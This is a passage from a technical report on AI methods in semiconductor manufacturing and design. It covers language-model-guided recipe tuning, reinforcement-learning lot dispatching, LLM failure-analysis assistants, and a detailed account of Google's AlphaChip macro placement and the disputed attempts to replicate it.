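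Other groups combine language models with conventional optimisers, much as Lam combined an engineer with an algorithm. *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data* (2026) uses this approach to calibrate a simulator of the Bosch process, which cuts deep trenches by alternating between etching and coating the walls. The simulator has parameters that nobody can measure directly, so the researchers adjust them until the simulated trenches match a few real cross-sections. A language model proposes the early adjustments, when there are too few results for the statistical surrogate to be reliable. The model also gives a short physical reason for each adjustment, which may help with a problem that Kanarik and colleagues foresaw, that engineers would hesitate to accept recipes they could not understand.

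A language model can also mislead an optimiser that relies on it. *LGBO*, proposed in *Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* (2026), uses the model's preferences as a prior belief that later measurements can override. The paper proves that bad advice can worsen the optimiser's performance by only a bounded amount. Its laboratory test used a battery-style electrolyte, not a chip process, so the proof is more relevant to fabs.

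The agent in *VPEvolve* (2026) edits recipes for computational lithography, in which software adjusts mask patterns so that the printed shapes come out as intended. It keeps a bank of lessons from earlier trials. The comparison methods include an agent without such a bank and Bayesian optimisation. Software can supply the feedback for this task, which makes trial and error practical, but an etching or deposition recipe must eventually be tested on a real machine.

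Experiments on real machines tend to involve fewer settings. In *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films*, researchers used Bayesian optimisation to adjust four settings of a machine that deposits gallium oxide, a semiconductor. They extracted a rule of thumb from the results, and a person then used it to repeat the search by hand, nearly matching the algorithm's best film after 58 runs. This shows that engineers can reuse what an optimiser finds, though it isn't a fair comparison between the person and the algorithm, because the person started with the rule.

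Banad and Sharif point out that language models can also propose recipe steps that a fab's approved machines cannot carry out. A simulator catches such steps only if it includes the limits of those machines.

### Choosing the next lot

Scheduling is a different kind of problem because it involves a great many simple decisions. Whenever a machine becomes free, a person or program must choose which waiting lot it processes next, which is called dispatching. Yeganeh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train programs to dispatch lots. In this method, a program makes decisions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to increase its reward.

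It is hard to work out which decisions led to the reward. A fab makes thousands of dispatching decisions in six hours, and the effect of any one of them on output may appear much later. Standard methods pass credit back along the sequence of decisions, but the next decision in a fab often concerns an unrelated machine. Yeganeh and colleagues instead grouped decisions whose effects overlapped in time and trained the program on each group's combined result, which is what "event-driven" means in the paper's title. With the same learning algorithm and stored data, a standard method produced 3.4 percent less than a first-in-first-out rule, while the grouped method produced 18 percent more.

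The tests ran in a detailed simulator built on about a month of industrial data, for a case modelled on an STMicroelectronics fab. The researchers trained on 21 scenarios and tested on ten others, each three times, over 90 work shifts. They compared the programs with three simple policies: random choice, first in first out, and shortest job first.

| Dispatching policy | Throughput compared with first in first out |
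|---|---|
| Random choice | −21.2% (± 3.0) |
| Shortest job first | +13.9% (± 4.1) |
| Best program trained only on stored data | +18.0% (± 5.3) |
| Best program trained by interacting with the simulator | +20.7% (± 5.1) |

The best program raised throughput by about 6 percent compared with shortest job first, a rule that needs no AI. This comparison is more relevant than the gain of about 42 percentage points over random choice that the paper's discussion emphasises, because no fab would dispatch at random. The margins of error for the program and shortest job first overlap, but both faced the same scenarios, so comparing them scenario by scenario would be more precise.

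Even a 6 percent gain would be valuable in a fab that cost tens of billions of dollars, but its effect on learning would be smaller. If the gain lasted and the number of wafers in the fab stayed the same, Little's law implies that a 12-week cycle would shrink by less than five days.

The gain might not last. At three shifts a day, 90 shifts is a month, but a lot can spend three months in an advanced fab. A policy that favours quick jobs can look good for a month by leaving slow lots until later. The study also left out due dates, which working fabs have to respect. Yeganeh and colleagues say these could be added, and they want to test the method on more than a month of data.

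The researchers report no trial in a working fab, and one would be hard to prepare from past records alone. They compared versions of one program saved at different points in its training, and the training error did not reliably predict how well each version would perform. Two versions had the same error, but one raised throughput by 12.6 percent and the other by 17.1 percent. A fab would need an accurate simulator to tell them apart, or would have to risk testing them in live production. The code is public but the industrial data and simulator are not, so outsiders cannot repeat the reported results.

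### Explaining why a chip failed

Failure analysis is closer to the slow part of yield learning. Engineers work from test results, microscope images, machine logs and reports of past cases. Two recent systems use language models for part of this work.

*Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (Dobrovsky, Schekotihin and Burmer, 2025) describes an assistant built for engineers at the German chipmaker Infineon. An engineer types a question, such as how to proceed after finding an air pocket in a chip's package, and the assistant decides which tools to use. It can search Infineon's internal wiki and its database of past analyses, and run an image model that looks for air pockets in acoustic scans.

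The researchers wrote or collected reference answers to 15 questions and tested many versions of the agent in more than 2,000 runs. The best version averaged 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. Access to relevant documents improved results, but special tools for reasoning about causes did not do so consistently. The clarity of the question mattered more than the design of the agent. One type of agent tended to plan steps it could not carry out, such as manual electrical tests.

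A language model called Mixtral, not an engineer, graded the answers by comparing them with reference answers. The best version of the agent also ran on Mixtral, and models may favour answers written in their own style, so the score could be too high. Choosing the best of many versions on the same 15 questions also tends to inflate the score. However, Mixtral is an old model, and a newer one might do considerably better. Infineon put the system on its internal cloud as a proof of concept, with a form for user ratings, but the paper contains no results from users.

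In *SemiFA*, Kaushik (2026) went further and tried to automate the whole report. His system classifies an image of a defective wafer, suggests causes, estimates the severity and recommends changes to the recipe in 48 seconds. The classifier was right on 129 of 140 test images, or 92.1 percent. Most of the images are maps that show which dies on a wafer failed. The full set has 930 images, of which 572 came from a real production line. A program drew another 318 to represent scratches, particles and cracked edges, for which Kaushik found no public data.

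Five of the 14 test images that the system labelled defect-free showed defective wafers, an important kind of error that the average does not show. Banad and Sharif also warn that a classifier trained on artificial images can learn what the drawings look like without learning how real failures arise. It may then score well on similar drawings but fail on real wafers.

There is much less evidence on causes than on classification. Kaushik tested the system's suggested causes on five cases, for which he wrote the machine logs and the records of earlier defects himself, drawing on seven years in the industry. Another language model, GPT-4o, scored the suggestions on how specific, useful and consistent with the supplied evidence they were. The score rose from 2.74 to 3.60 out of 5 when the system had the logs and earlier records as well as a description of the defect. With the logs alone, it was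 3.73.

None of these criteria measures whether the suggested cause was the true one, and because the cases were invented, there was no failed chip to cut open and check. The logs probably also made the task easier than it would be in a fab, where an engineer has to find the one relevant alarm among many irrelevant ones. No independent engineer reviewed the results. Kaushik recommends that qualified staff check the system's severity ratings and recipe changes before anyone acts on them.

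He estimates that the system is 150 to 300 times faster than an expert at reviewing images and writing a report, which may take the expert several hours. The full analysis, including the physical examination of the chip, takes days to weeks by his account. Even an instant report would leave most of that time unchanged.

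## Google's graph placement method and its original results

Design software can estimate the quality of a chip layout within hours or days, so a program that lays out chips gets feedback much sooner than one that has to wait for finished wafers. Google made the best-known attempt to use this fast feedback. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that decides where a chip's large components go. The paper reports that in under six hours the program produced layouts that matched or beat those of Google's own engineers. Google later named the method AlphaChip and says it has used it for several generations of its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip designed for AI.

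### Macro placement as an optimisation problem

A TPU consists of dozens of blocks, such as memory controllers and computing cores, and engineers lay out each block separately. They start from a netlist, which lists the block's components and the connections, or nets, between them. A netlist is a hypergraph, a network in which one connection can join more than two points.

The largest components are the macros, mostly memories, and a TPU block has up to a few hundred of them. The rest are standard cells, millions of small logic gates that fill the space between the macros. Standard cells are so small that conventional software can treat them as points and place them almost optimally. Macros are harder to place because they are large rectangles that must not overlap.

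A good layout keeps connected components close together, since long wires slow signals down and use more power. But each part of a chip has room for a limited number of wires. If too many have to cross the same area, a problem called congestion, some must take detours, and in bad cases the software cannot route them all. Packing components too densely causes similar problems. The layout with the shortest estimated wires may therefore be impossible to build.

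A thousand groups of components can be arranged on a grid of 1,000 cells in more than 10^2,500 ways, which is too many to try, although a layout does not have to be the best one to be useful. Engineers usually place the macros using commercial tools, wait up to 72 hours for the software to evaluate the layout, and then adjust it.

Researchers have tried to automate chip placement since the 1960s. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve it, but sometimes accepts a change that makes it worse to avoid getting stuck. RePlAce, an academic program, treats components as electric charges that repel each other and moves them all at once.

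### How the program produces a layout

Google's method, like the dispatching programs of Yeganeh and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The program starts with an empty grid, about 30 rows by 30 columns on average, and a list of macros sorted from largest to smallest.
2. For the first macro, a neural network gives every grid cell a probability. A mask rules out cells where the macro would overlap another or push the density above 60 percent, and the program draws one of the remaining cells at random according to the probabilities.
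3. It repeats this for each macro until all of them are on the grid.
4. A simpler algorithm adds the standard cells, which a partitioning program has already grouped into a few thousand clusters. It treats the connections as springs that pull components together, and pushes overlapping components apart.
5. The program calculates a reward for the finished layout and uses it to adjust the network.

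After training, the program moves the macros slightly to line them up with the chip's power grid. A commercial tool then places the individual standard cells.

To choose a good position for a memory, the network needs information about what the memory connects to. A graph neural network provides it. The network describes each component i by a list of 32 numbers, v_i, which it first computes from the component's type, size and position. It then repeats two updates:

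e_ij = f(v_i, v_j, w_ij)

v_i = the average of e_ij over all neighbours j

Here e_ij describes the connection between components i and j, w_ij is a weight for that connection, and f is a layer of the network whose parameters change during training. After one round, a memory's description includes information about its neighbours, and after two rounds it also includes information about its neighbours' neighbours. Memories that handle the same stream of data end up with similar descriptions. Mirhoseini and colleagues suggest this is why the program tends to place them near each other.

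### The reward and the training algorithm

The reward is zero until the layout is complete. It is then

R = −W − λC − γD

where W is the estimated wirelength, C the congestion and D the density. The weights λ and γ were both 0.01 in the published experiments. For each net, the program estimates the wirelength as half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle around the components that the net joins:

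(x_max − x_min + 1) + (y_max − y_min + 1)

It then scales these lengths and adds them up. For congestion, it estimates how much of each grid cell's wiring capacity is used and averages the estimates for the most congested 10 percent of cells.

Commercial software judges a layout more accurately, but it takes hours or days. The program needs tens of thousands of layouts to learn from, so each reward has to take only milliseconds to calculate. The disadvantage, as Markov (2024) points out in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, is that the reward includes no timing analysis. Mirhoseini and colleagues instead rely on wirelength's correlation with speed and power.

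The training algorithm is called proximal policy optimisation. A second network predicts the reward from a partly finished layout. If the actual reward is higher than predicted, the algorithm makes the choices that led to it more likely, and if it is lower, less likely. It does this by maximising the average of

min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where A measures how much better the result was than expected, and r is the new probability of a choice divided by the old one. The clip function limits r to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, for example, the algorithm gains nothing by making a successful choice more than 20 percent likelier in one update. A few lucky layouts therefore cannot change the network too much.

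### Learning from earlier chips

Older placement programs start from scratch on every block. Google's researchers wanted theirs to improve with experience, so they trained it in stages. They first generated 2,000 layouts for each of five TPU blocks and trained the graph network to predict the quality of these 10,000 layouts. They then used it as the front end of the placement network and trained the combined network on up to 20 blocks for 48 hours. For a new block, they fine-tuned the network by training it further on that block alone.

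Networks pre-trained on 20 blocks produced better layouts of a test block than networks pre-trained on two or five. On Ariane, an open-source processor, a pre-trained network reached its best results more than 30 hours sooner than one trained from scratch. The researchers measured both effects with their own cost function, not with the commercial tool's estimates of timing and power.

The advantage of pre-training may also depend on the version of the code. According to the documentation for *Circuit Training*, the code Google later released, improvements to the code allowed training from scratch to match or beat fine-tuning on Ariane. Pre-training would then mainly save time, at least on that design.

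### A worked example of the cost

For example, a block might have two memories, A and B, with one cluster of logic between them, all in one row of the grid. One net joins A to the logic, a second joins B to the logic, and a third joins all three. In a tight layout, the components sit in columns 2, 3 and 4, and the nets have estimated lengths of 3, 3 and 4, for a total of 10. In a loose layout, they sit in columns 1, 3 and 5, and the lengths are 4, 4 and 6, for a total of 14. Dividing the totals by 100 to scale them gives W = 0.10 for the tight layout and W = 0.14 for the loose one.

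Suppose that, once the rest of the block's wiring is included, the busiest cells need 140 percent of the available wiring space in the tight layout and 80 percent in the loose one. The cost is the reward with its sign reversed, so a lower cost is better.

| | Tight layout | Loose layout |
|---|---|---|
| Wirelength, W | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Congestion, C | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Density, D | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Cost with λ = 0.01 and γ = 0.01 | 0.120 | 0.153 |
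| Cost with λ = 0.5 and γ = 1.0 | 1.40 | 1.04 |

The tight layout ranks first with the published weights, even though its wires do not fit. The weights in the bottom row reverse the ranking. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) reports that these weights come from Google's released code.

The difference is just as large on a real design, Ariane. *Circuit Training* gives it an average wirelength of 0.1013, congestion of 0.9174 and density of 0.5502. Wirelength makes up 87 percent of the cost of a layout with these values under the published weights, but 9 percent under the weights in the code. Mirhoseini and colleagues found that a congestion weight of 0.1, ten times their usual setting, gave the best compromise on one TPU block.

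### The comparison on five blocks

The main test used five TPU blocks outside the training set. Mirhoseini and colleagues compared the method's layouts with those of RePlAce and with those Google's engineers had made for the previous TPU. In each case a commercial tool placed the standard cells around the macros and estimated the results.

The table gives the figures for RePlAce, the engineers and Google's program, in that order. The worst delay is how late the slowest signal arrives, and the total delay is the sum of the lateness across the whole block. Lower figures are better on every measure.

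| Block | Worst delay (ps) | Total delay (ns) | Power (W) | Wirelength (m) | Horizontal congestion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 374 / 136 / 84 | 233.7 / 47.6 / 23.3 | 3.70 / 3.74 / 3.59 | 52.14 / 51.12 / 51.29 | 1.82 / 0.13 / 0.34 |
| 2 | 97 / 75 / 59 | 6.6 / 98.1 / 170 | 3.52 / 3.56 / 3.13 | 61.07 / 62.92 / 59.11 | 1.58 / 0.23 / 0.45 |
| 3 | 193 / 18 / 11 | 3.9 / 0.2 / 2.2 | 1.36 / 1.42 / 1.38 | 18.84 / 20.74 / 20.80 | 0.19 / 0.22 / 0.04 |
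| 4 | 58 / 58 / 52 | 11.2 / 17.9 / 0.7 | 2.21 / 2.17 / 2.21 | 27.37 / 29.16 / 28.50 | 0.03 / 0.00 / 0.03 |
| 5 | 156 / 107 / 68 | 254.6 / 97.2 / 141.0 | 3.24 / 3.23 / 3.28 | 31.83 / 37.99 / 36.59 | 0.04 / 0.00 / 0.01 |

The program's layouts had a lower worst delay than the engineers' in all five blocks. Their total delay was lower in two blocks and higher in three. They used less power in three blocks and slightly more in two, and their wires were shorter in three and slightly longer in two. On average, their wires were 2.3 percent shorter and they used 3.1 percent less power.

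Block 2 accounts for most of the power saving, and without it the average saving is less than 1 percent. The program's layout of that block also took up 16 percent less area, a surprisingly large difference for a method that only moves components. The paper's abstract describes the layouts as superior or comparable to those of humans in all key metrics, which is generous for the total delays in blocks 2, 3 and 5.

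With five blocks and one layout per method, differences of a percent or two could easily be due to chance. The engineers' figures also came from the TPU team, which may have used a slightly different version of the commercial tool. The engineers may have stopped once their layouts met the targets, whereas the program kept looking for improvements.

RePlAce produced the shortest wires in blocks 3, 4 and 5. But Mirhoseini and colleagues judged its layouts of blocks 1, 2 and 3 unusable, because the worst delay was well above 150 picoseconds or congestion was above 1 percent. They ran RePlAce mostly with its default settings and did not use its timing optimisation option.

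RePlAce took less than an hour on one ordinary processor. Google's program ran for up to six hours on 16 graphics processors and 160 ordinary ones. If one graphics processor counts as ten ordinary ones, as the researchers assume elsewhere in the paper, it used up to 1,920 processor-hours per block, not including pre-training.

The researchers also tried simulated annealing with 80 combinations of settings and starting points, and gave it 18 hours. Its best layouts averaged 14.4 percent more wirelength and 24.1 percent more congestion than those from Google's method. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, reported a similar comparison for each block, with wirelength gaps of 2 to 29 percent. These figures are the program's quick estimates, so they do not show how the annealed layouts would have compared on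 timing or power.

### The claim of six hours

Fine-tuning on one block takes at most six hours. That excludes 48 hours of pre-training, but Google can reuse the pre-trained network for many blocks. When Google first used the method in production, placement took eight hours on average because the team added a round of simulated annealing to improve the result. The team later replaced that round with a step that takes a few minutes. After placement, an outside company did the detailed routing and distributed the clock signal.

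The estimates of how long human engineers take are less precise. Mirhoseini and colleagues write that engineers take months, but give several weeks for one TPU block. Jeff Dean, a co-author who led Google's AI research, told VentureBeat that placement and routing takes several weeks (*Google claims its AI can design computer chips in under 6 hours*). The researchers do not report a timed trial in which engineers and the program started from the same netlist.

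Engineers also spend part of this time waiting for evaluations. Ten evaluations of 72 hours each take a month, even with no breaks between them. The program avoids most of that wait by using its quick estimate of quality during training, and a commercial tool evaluates only the final layouts.

### What Google released

Goldie and Mirhoseini announced the method in *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* in April 2020, when the first version of the paper appeared. The final version followed in *Nature* in June 2021. It offered the code on reasonable request, but the details of the TPU blocks remained confidential.

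Google published code between January and July 2022, with Ariane as an example. In September 2024 it announced the name AlphaChip and pre-trained network weights. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip* reports that Google trained the weights on 20 TPU blocks.

Researchers have long disputed whether this is enough to reproduce the results. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) say in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the code fully reproduces the published method. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues say in a revised version of their 2023 paper, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, that neither the code nor the data was fully available as of November 2025. In particular, Google distributes only a compiled program, not the source code, for calculating the cost and placing the clusters. Nobody outside Google can repeat the five-block test, because the blocks are confidential.

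### Use in TPUs, Axion and MediaTek's chips

Goldie and colleagues list the layouts that Google's chip teams have used:

| Chip | Date | AlphaChip layouts |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | Tape-out in August 2020 | 10 |
| TPU v5p | Tape-out in September 2021 | 15 |
| Trillium, the sixth-generation TPU | Tape-out in October 2022 | 25 |
| Axion, a general-purpose data-centre processor | Adopted in March 2024 | 7 |

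According to The Decoder, AlphaChip's layouts had wires 3.2 percent shorter than human experts' layouts in TPU v5e and 6.2 percent shorter in Trillium. These are Google's own averages for confidential designs. If they cover only the blocks where the TPU team chose AlphaChip's layout, they overstate its usual advantage, because the team had reason to choose it where it did best.

The tape-outs are better evidence, since a faulty layout would delay Google by months and require a new set of masks. Goldie and colleagues say that the TPU team took a long time to trust the layouts, even after they had beaten the experts' layouts on the usual measures. The team used more of them in each generation, which suggests that they work well in practice but does not show that they were better than what commercial placement software could have produced.

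Google says it also ran a blind internal comparison with two leading commercial programs in May 2020. AlphaChip beat one by 13 to 4 with 3 ties, and the other by 15 to 1 with 4 ties. This would be the most useful comparison for a chip company, but Goldie and colleagues say the software licences forbid public comparisons. They don't name the programs or give the measurements behind the scores.

MediaTek, a large designer of phone chips, provides the main endorsement from outside Google. In Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, MediaTek says it extended the method and combined it with "the industry's best practices". Google DeepMind adds that this sped up the development of MediaTek's most advanced chips and improved their power, performance and area. The article gives no figures for these gains, and because MediaTek also used other techniques, it is hard to tell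 how much AlphaChip contributed.

### How much placement can change

Tom's Hardware's *Google unveils AlphaChip AI-assisted chip design technology* says layout has traditionally been the longest and most labour-intensive phase of chip development. That claim is hard to reconcile with Wong and colleagues' estimate that verification can take up to 70 percent of a project's effort. Layout also includes much more than placing macros.

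If macro placement holds up an 18-month design for two months and a program cuts that delay to a day, the design phase becomes about 11 percent shorter. A full cycle of three and a half years, like that of OpenAI's Jalapeño, shrinks by about 5 percent. The real saving is probably smaller, because engineers can lay out several blocks at once while colleagues are still verifying the RTL.

It could also be larger if fast placement changed how engineers design chips. A pre-trained network can produce a rough layout in less than a second, so a team could see the physical consequences of many designs before choosing one. Mirhoseini and colleagues consider this a major benefit but report no experiment that tests it. They also estimate that the method could save thousands of hours of work per TPU generation. At 2,000 hours per engineer per year, even 10,000 hours is a year's work for five engineers,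 whose pay is a small part of the cost of an advanced chip.

The effect on performance is harder to estimate because later steps can fix some of a layout's flaws. In Block 1, the slowest signal was 84 picoseconds late in the program's layout and 136 picoseconds late in the engineers'. If the target clock cycle were 1,000 picoseconds and nobody fixed the delays, the program's version could run about 5 percent faster. In practice, engineers keep working until the block meets its target speed, so a better placement may mainly save them effort.

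Power savings are more likely to last. They averaged 3.1 percent in the five-block test, and the same saving across a whole chip would raise its performance per watt by about 3 percent. By comparison, OpenAI's first revision of Jalapeño raised performance per watt by roughly 25 percent.

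## Replications of graph placement and the dispute over them

Google's five-block comparison used confidential circuits, so outsiders have had to test the method on other circuits. The most thorough attempt comes from the University of California, San Diego. In the 2023 version of *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues found that Google's released code produced longer wires than commercial software did, and usually longer than simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s. The leaders of the Google project replied that the San Diego group had not run the method properly. The San Diego group then repeated much of the work under conditions closer to Google's and reached the same overall conclusion.

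### Rebuilding the method

Cheng and colleagues first had to work out what the compiled parts of Google's code did and write open versions of them. These parts place clusters of standard cells and calculate the proxy cost, the quick estimate that guides training. They also wrote their own simulated annealing program, because Google had not released the one it used for comparison.

The San Diego group found several differences between the code and the paper in *Nature*. The code starts from a circuit in which a commercial tool has already placed every component, and it uses these locations to group the standard cells, which the paper doesn't mention. The paper also describes links between components that depend on how many registers lie between them, which would give the network some information about timing, but the code uses only direct connections. Google engineers recommended a different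 set of weights for the proxy cost, 0.5 for both congestion and density, and the group adopted it.

The main tests used three open-source designs. Ariane, the processor Google used as its public example, has 133 macros. BlackParrot, a four-core processor, has 220, and a larger design called MemPool Group has 324. The group prepared each design for an academic 45 nm process and a commercial 12 nm process, which made six test cases.

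The five alternatives to Google's code were a commercial placer from the software company Cadence, RePlAce, simulated annealing, layouts by human engineers, and Nvidia's AutoDMP, which uses Bayesian optimisation to tune a relative of RePlAce that runs on graphics processors.

The group's annealing program swaps, shifts, mirrors or moves macros, and accepts a change that raises the cost by Δ with probability

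e^(−Δ/T)

where T, the temperature, falls during the run. A change that adds 0.01 to the cost has a 37 percent chance of acceptance when T is 0.01, but less than 1 percent when T is 0.002. The program therefore explores widely at first and becomes more selective later. Cheng and colleagues ran 320 copies in parallel for 12.5 hours and kept the layout with the lowest proxy cost. If each copy used one processor, that is 4,000 processor-hours, nearly three times what Google's researchers gave their own annealing program. The extra computing may explain part of the better result.

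A Cadence tool then finished every layout by placing the standard cells, distributing the clock signal, routing the wires and trying to fix late signals. The San Diego group measured the finished layouts, whereas Google's published figures came from a stage before detailed routing.

### Results on the six test cases

The table shows the total length of the routed wires, with the result from Google's code set to 100 in each row. The group could not get RePlAce to work on MemPool Group.

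| Test case | Cadence | AutoDMP | Engineers | Annealing | RePlAce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane, 45 nm | 82.9 | 76.9 | 95.6 | 82.0 | 94.2 |
| BlackParrot, 45 nm | 62.8 | 63.4 | 70.3 | 83.9 | 89.5 |
| MemPool Group, 45 nm | 83.4 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 101.9 | – |
| Ariane, 12 nm | 86.5 | 88.5 | 106.4 | 92.5 | 104.2 |
| BlackParrot, 12 nm | 59.3 | 58.7 | 64.2 | 73.1 | 79.8 |
| MemPool Group, 12 nm | 82.1 | 84.3 | 88.8 | 99.1 | – |

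Cadence's placer and AutoDMP beat Google's code in every case, by up to 41 percent. On BlackParrot at 12 nm, their layouts also used about 8 percent less power. Compared with layouts from Google's code, the engineers' layouts of the two larger designs had shorter wires and used 3 to 8 percent less power.

Google's code did best on the smallest design. On Ariane at 45 nm, it had the best timing of all six methods, with a total delay of 26 nanoseconds, compared with 47 for the engineers, 87 for annealing and 197 for Cadence's placer. It had a lower total delay than annealing in four of the six cases.

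However, timing varies widely between runs. When Cheng and colleagues ran Google's code 18 times on Ariane, the total delay averaged 65 nanoseconds with a standard deviation of 37. If timing varies as much on TPU blocks as on Ariane, the single layouts in Google's comparison are too few to compare timing. Annealing's wirelength and proxy cost were much more consistent, but its timing was also erratic.

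Ariane is also an easy test. The group randomly swapped macros of the same size in finished layouts. This lengthened Ariane's wires by 16 percent but raised its power by only 1.5 percent. BlackParrot's wires grew by 34 percent and its power by 6.5 percent, and the software could not finish any of the shuffled layouts of MemPool Group. Careful placement therefore matters most in the larger designs, where Google's code did worse than the engineers.

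### How well the proxy cost predicts the finished layout

Annealing had the lowest proxy cost in four of the six cases. Google's code, which was trained to minimize that cost, had the lowest in the other two, both versions of MemPool Group. At 45 nm, its layout of that design had a proxy cost of 1.25, compared with 1.57 for the layout from Cadence's placer. But the Cadence layout was better after routing, with 17 percent shorter wires and a total delay of 1 nanosecond instead of 119.

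To measure the problem within a single method, Cheng and colleagues took 15 layouts of Ariane that Google's code had produced and compared them in pairs. They used Kendall's rank correlation,

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

where a pair agrees if the layout with the lower proxy cost is also the better one after routing. The correlation was 0.26 for wirelength, 0.20 for the worst delay, and 0.05 for both power and total delay. At 0.05, the proxy cost picks the better of two layouts about 52 percent of the time. With only 15 layouts, even a correlation of 0.26 could easily arise by chance.

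Goldie and colleagues point out that nearly all these correlations are positive, and that weak proxies are common in machine learning, as when a language model learns by guessing the next word. They also object that the group included only layouts with a proxy cost below 0.9, which left out most of its own results. The objection is reasonable, because a measure may distinguish good layouts from bad ones even if it cannot rank the good ones. But an optimiser needs that ranking once it has found good layouts.

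The group later repeated the exercise with 30 layouts of Ariane in a 7 nm process. The correlation rose to 0.40 for wirelength and 0.32 for power, both unlikely to be due to chance. It was 0.05 for the worst delay and 0.09 for total delay. The proxy cost is therefore somewhat useful for predicting wirelength and power but almost useless for timing, as expected, since its formula includes no timing analysis.

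One of the later annealing experiments shows that the proxy cost can miss a large timing problem. The group made five layouts that differed only in how a program had grouped the standard cells beforehand. In four of them, the slowest signal was 95 to 104 picoseconds late. In the fifth, it was 398 picoseconds late, although the proxy cost was only about 2 percent higher.

### Markov's case against the *Nature* paper

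Igor Markov, a researcher in chip placement, made the broadest criticism of Google's claims in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, which *Communications of the ACM* published in November 2024. He compared the San Diego results with Google's documents and with *Stronger Baselines*, an unpublished 2022 study by a second Google team and outside co-authors, but ran no new experiments.

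That team had access to TPU blocks and Google's internal code. It tested both simulated annealing and reinforcement learning on 20 TPU blocks and 17 public circuits derived from IBM designs, with the same computing time for each method. It also gave annealing two more kinds of move and a better starting layout. According to Markov, annealing then usually beat reinforcement learning, and pre-training made little difference.

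The San Diego group ran its own tests on the same 17 public circuits. Annealing had a lower proxy cost than Google's code on all of them, and RePlAce's was lower still. On average, the estimated wire length in Google's layouts was about 15 percent greater than in annealing's and 35 percent greater than in RePlAce's. Commercial tools can't read the available files for these circuits, so the group couldn't check the finished layouts.

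Markov attributes such results to the design of Google's method. It places macros one at a time, whereas annealing can move a macro after placing it. It restricts macros to a coarse grid, which tends to push small ones apart, and it groups the standard cells into clusters before it knows where the macros will go. In one IBM circuit, the layout from reinforcement learning had 60 percent more wire than RePlAce's. The grid and clusters may help explain that gap, but not why Google's code did worse than San Diego's annealing program, which used the same grid and clusters. The one-at-a-time placement and the difficulty of training the network are more likely causes of that result.

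Markov also criticizes Google's own comparison, in which its method beat RePlAce. RePlAce's designers intended it for circuits with millions of separate components, but Markov says Google gave it clustered circuits, which have far fewer components and are harder to pack without overlaps.

He also tries to explain why Google would use an inferior method in real chips. He notes that companies often adopt their own tools to improve them, and that some blocks don't affect a chip's speed, so a mediocre layout would do little harm. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd because the TPU is worth far more to Google than a research paper. Neither side has published measurements from the production blocks that would settle the question.

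Some of Markov's accusations go beyond his evidence. He says that data leakage is likely, meaning that Google may have trained the network on circuits too similar to the ones used to test it. He cannot show that this happened, only that outsiders cannot rule it out while the circuits are secret. Goldie and colleagues deny leakage and all other misconduct.

They also say that Markov co-wrote *Stronger Baselines*, which his article doesn't disclose, and that he held a senior position at Synopsys, which sells competing software. According to them, an internal Google committee declined in February 2022 to publish the study because the study's data did not support its conclusions. They say they gave the committee short scripts with which reinforcement learning beat the improved annealing program. Outsiders cannot check either side's results on the TPU blocks. On the public IBM circuits, San Diego's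 separately written annealing program gives the disputed study some independent support.

### The authors' reply and the updated assessment

*That Chip Has Sailed*, the 2024 reply by Goldie and colleagues, is mostly about the San Diego study. Cheng and colleagues designed their updated assessment partly to answer that reply. *IEEE Transactions on Computer-Aided Design* received the assessment in March 2025 and accepted it on 6 December 2025 after two revisions. The third version of the group's preprint reproduces the accepted paper, so it dates from December 2025 or later.

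| Condition | Google, 2021 | San Diego, 2023 | San Diego, updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 TPU blocks | None | Google's released weights, and the group's own pre-training |
| Programs collecting experience | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| Graphics processors | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Training from scratch | – | 200 iterations | 400 iterations |
| Process | Below 7 nm | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm |

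The group also strengthened its simulated annealing program, whose parallel copies had previously run independently. The new version adds a 1994 technique called "go with the winners", which periodically replaces the layouts in the worst copies with those from the best.

**Pre-training.** Goldie and colleagues consider the lack of pre-training the most serious omission in the 2023 test, because learning from earlier chips is the main advantage they claim for their method. They compare the test to judging AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, without first training it on any games of Go. The San Diego group had followed Google's instructions for training from scratch and says the released code did not include pre-training scripts. Goldie and colleagues reply that the code always supported pre-training, which only means running it on several circuits.

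For the update, Cheng and colleagues used the weights that Google released in August 2024. They also pre-trained their own network on seven variants of Ariane, made by flipping the chip's outer connections or shifting them along its edge. They fine-tuned both networks on the original Ariane in three processes. Training from scratch took about as long to reach a good layout as fine-tuning either network, whereas Google's researchers had reported that it took five times as long. Google's weights led to better final layouts than the group's own pre-training, so the variety of TPU blocks in Google's pre-training seems to have helped.

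The group built a larger circuit, with 532 macros, from four copies of Ariane. Training from scratch failed on it, but both pre-trained networks learned to place it. The network with San Diego's pre-training improved sharply at 50 hours and then by only 4 percent over the next 125. Its training took far longer than the six hours in Google's paper, but the group used less hardware and probably a different kind of circuit.

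**Computing power.** The updated study uses about ten times as many programs to collect experience as the first, but half as many as Google. It also uses eight graphics processors, half as many as Google. Cheng and colleagues defend the eight processors by citing a 2022 paper by Google researchers that recommended that set-up, and say that using more than 256 collecting programs would add little speed. They list this criticism as fully answered. It is mostly answered, since longer training can compensate for fewer machines, but nobody outside Google has published a test with the full resources of the original.

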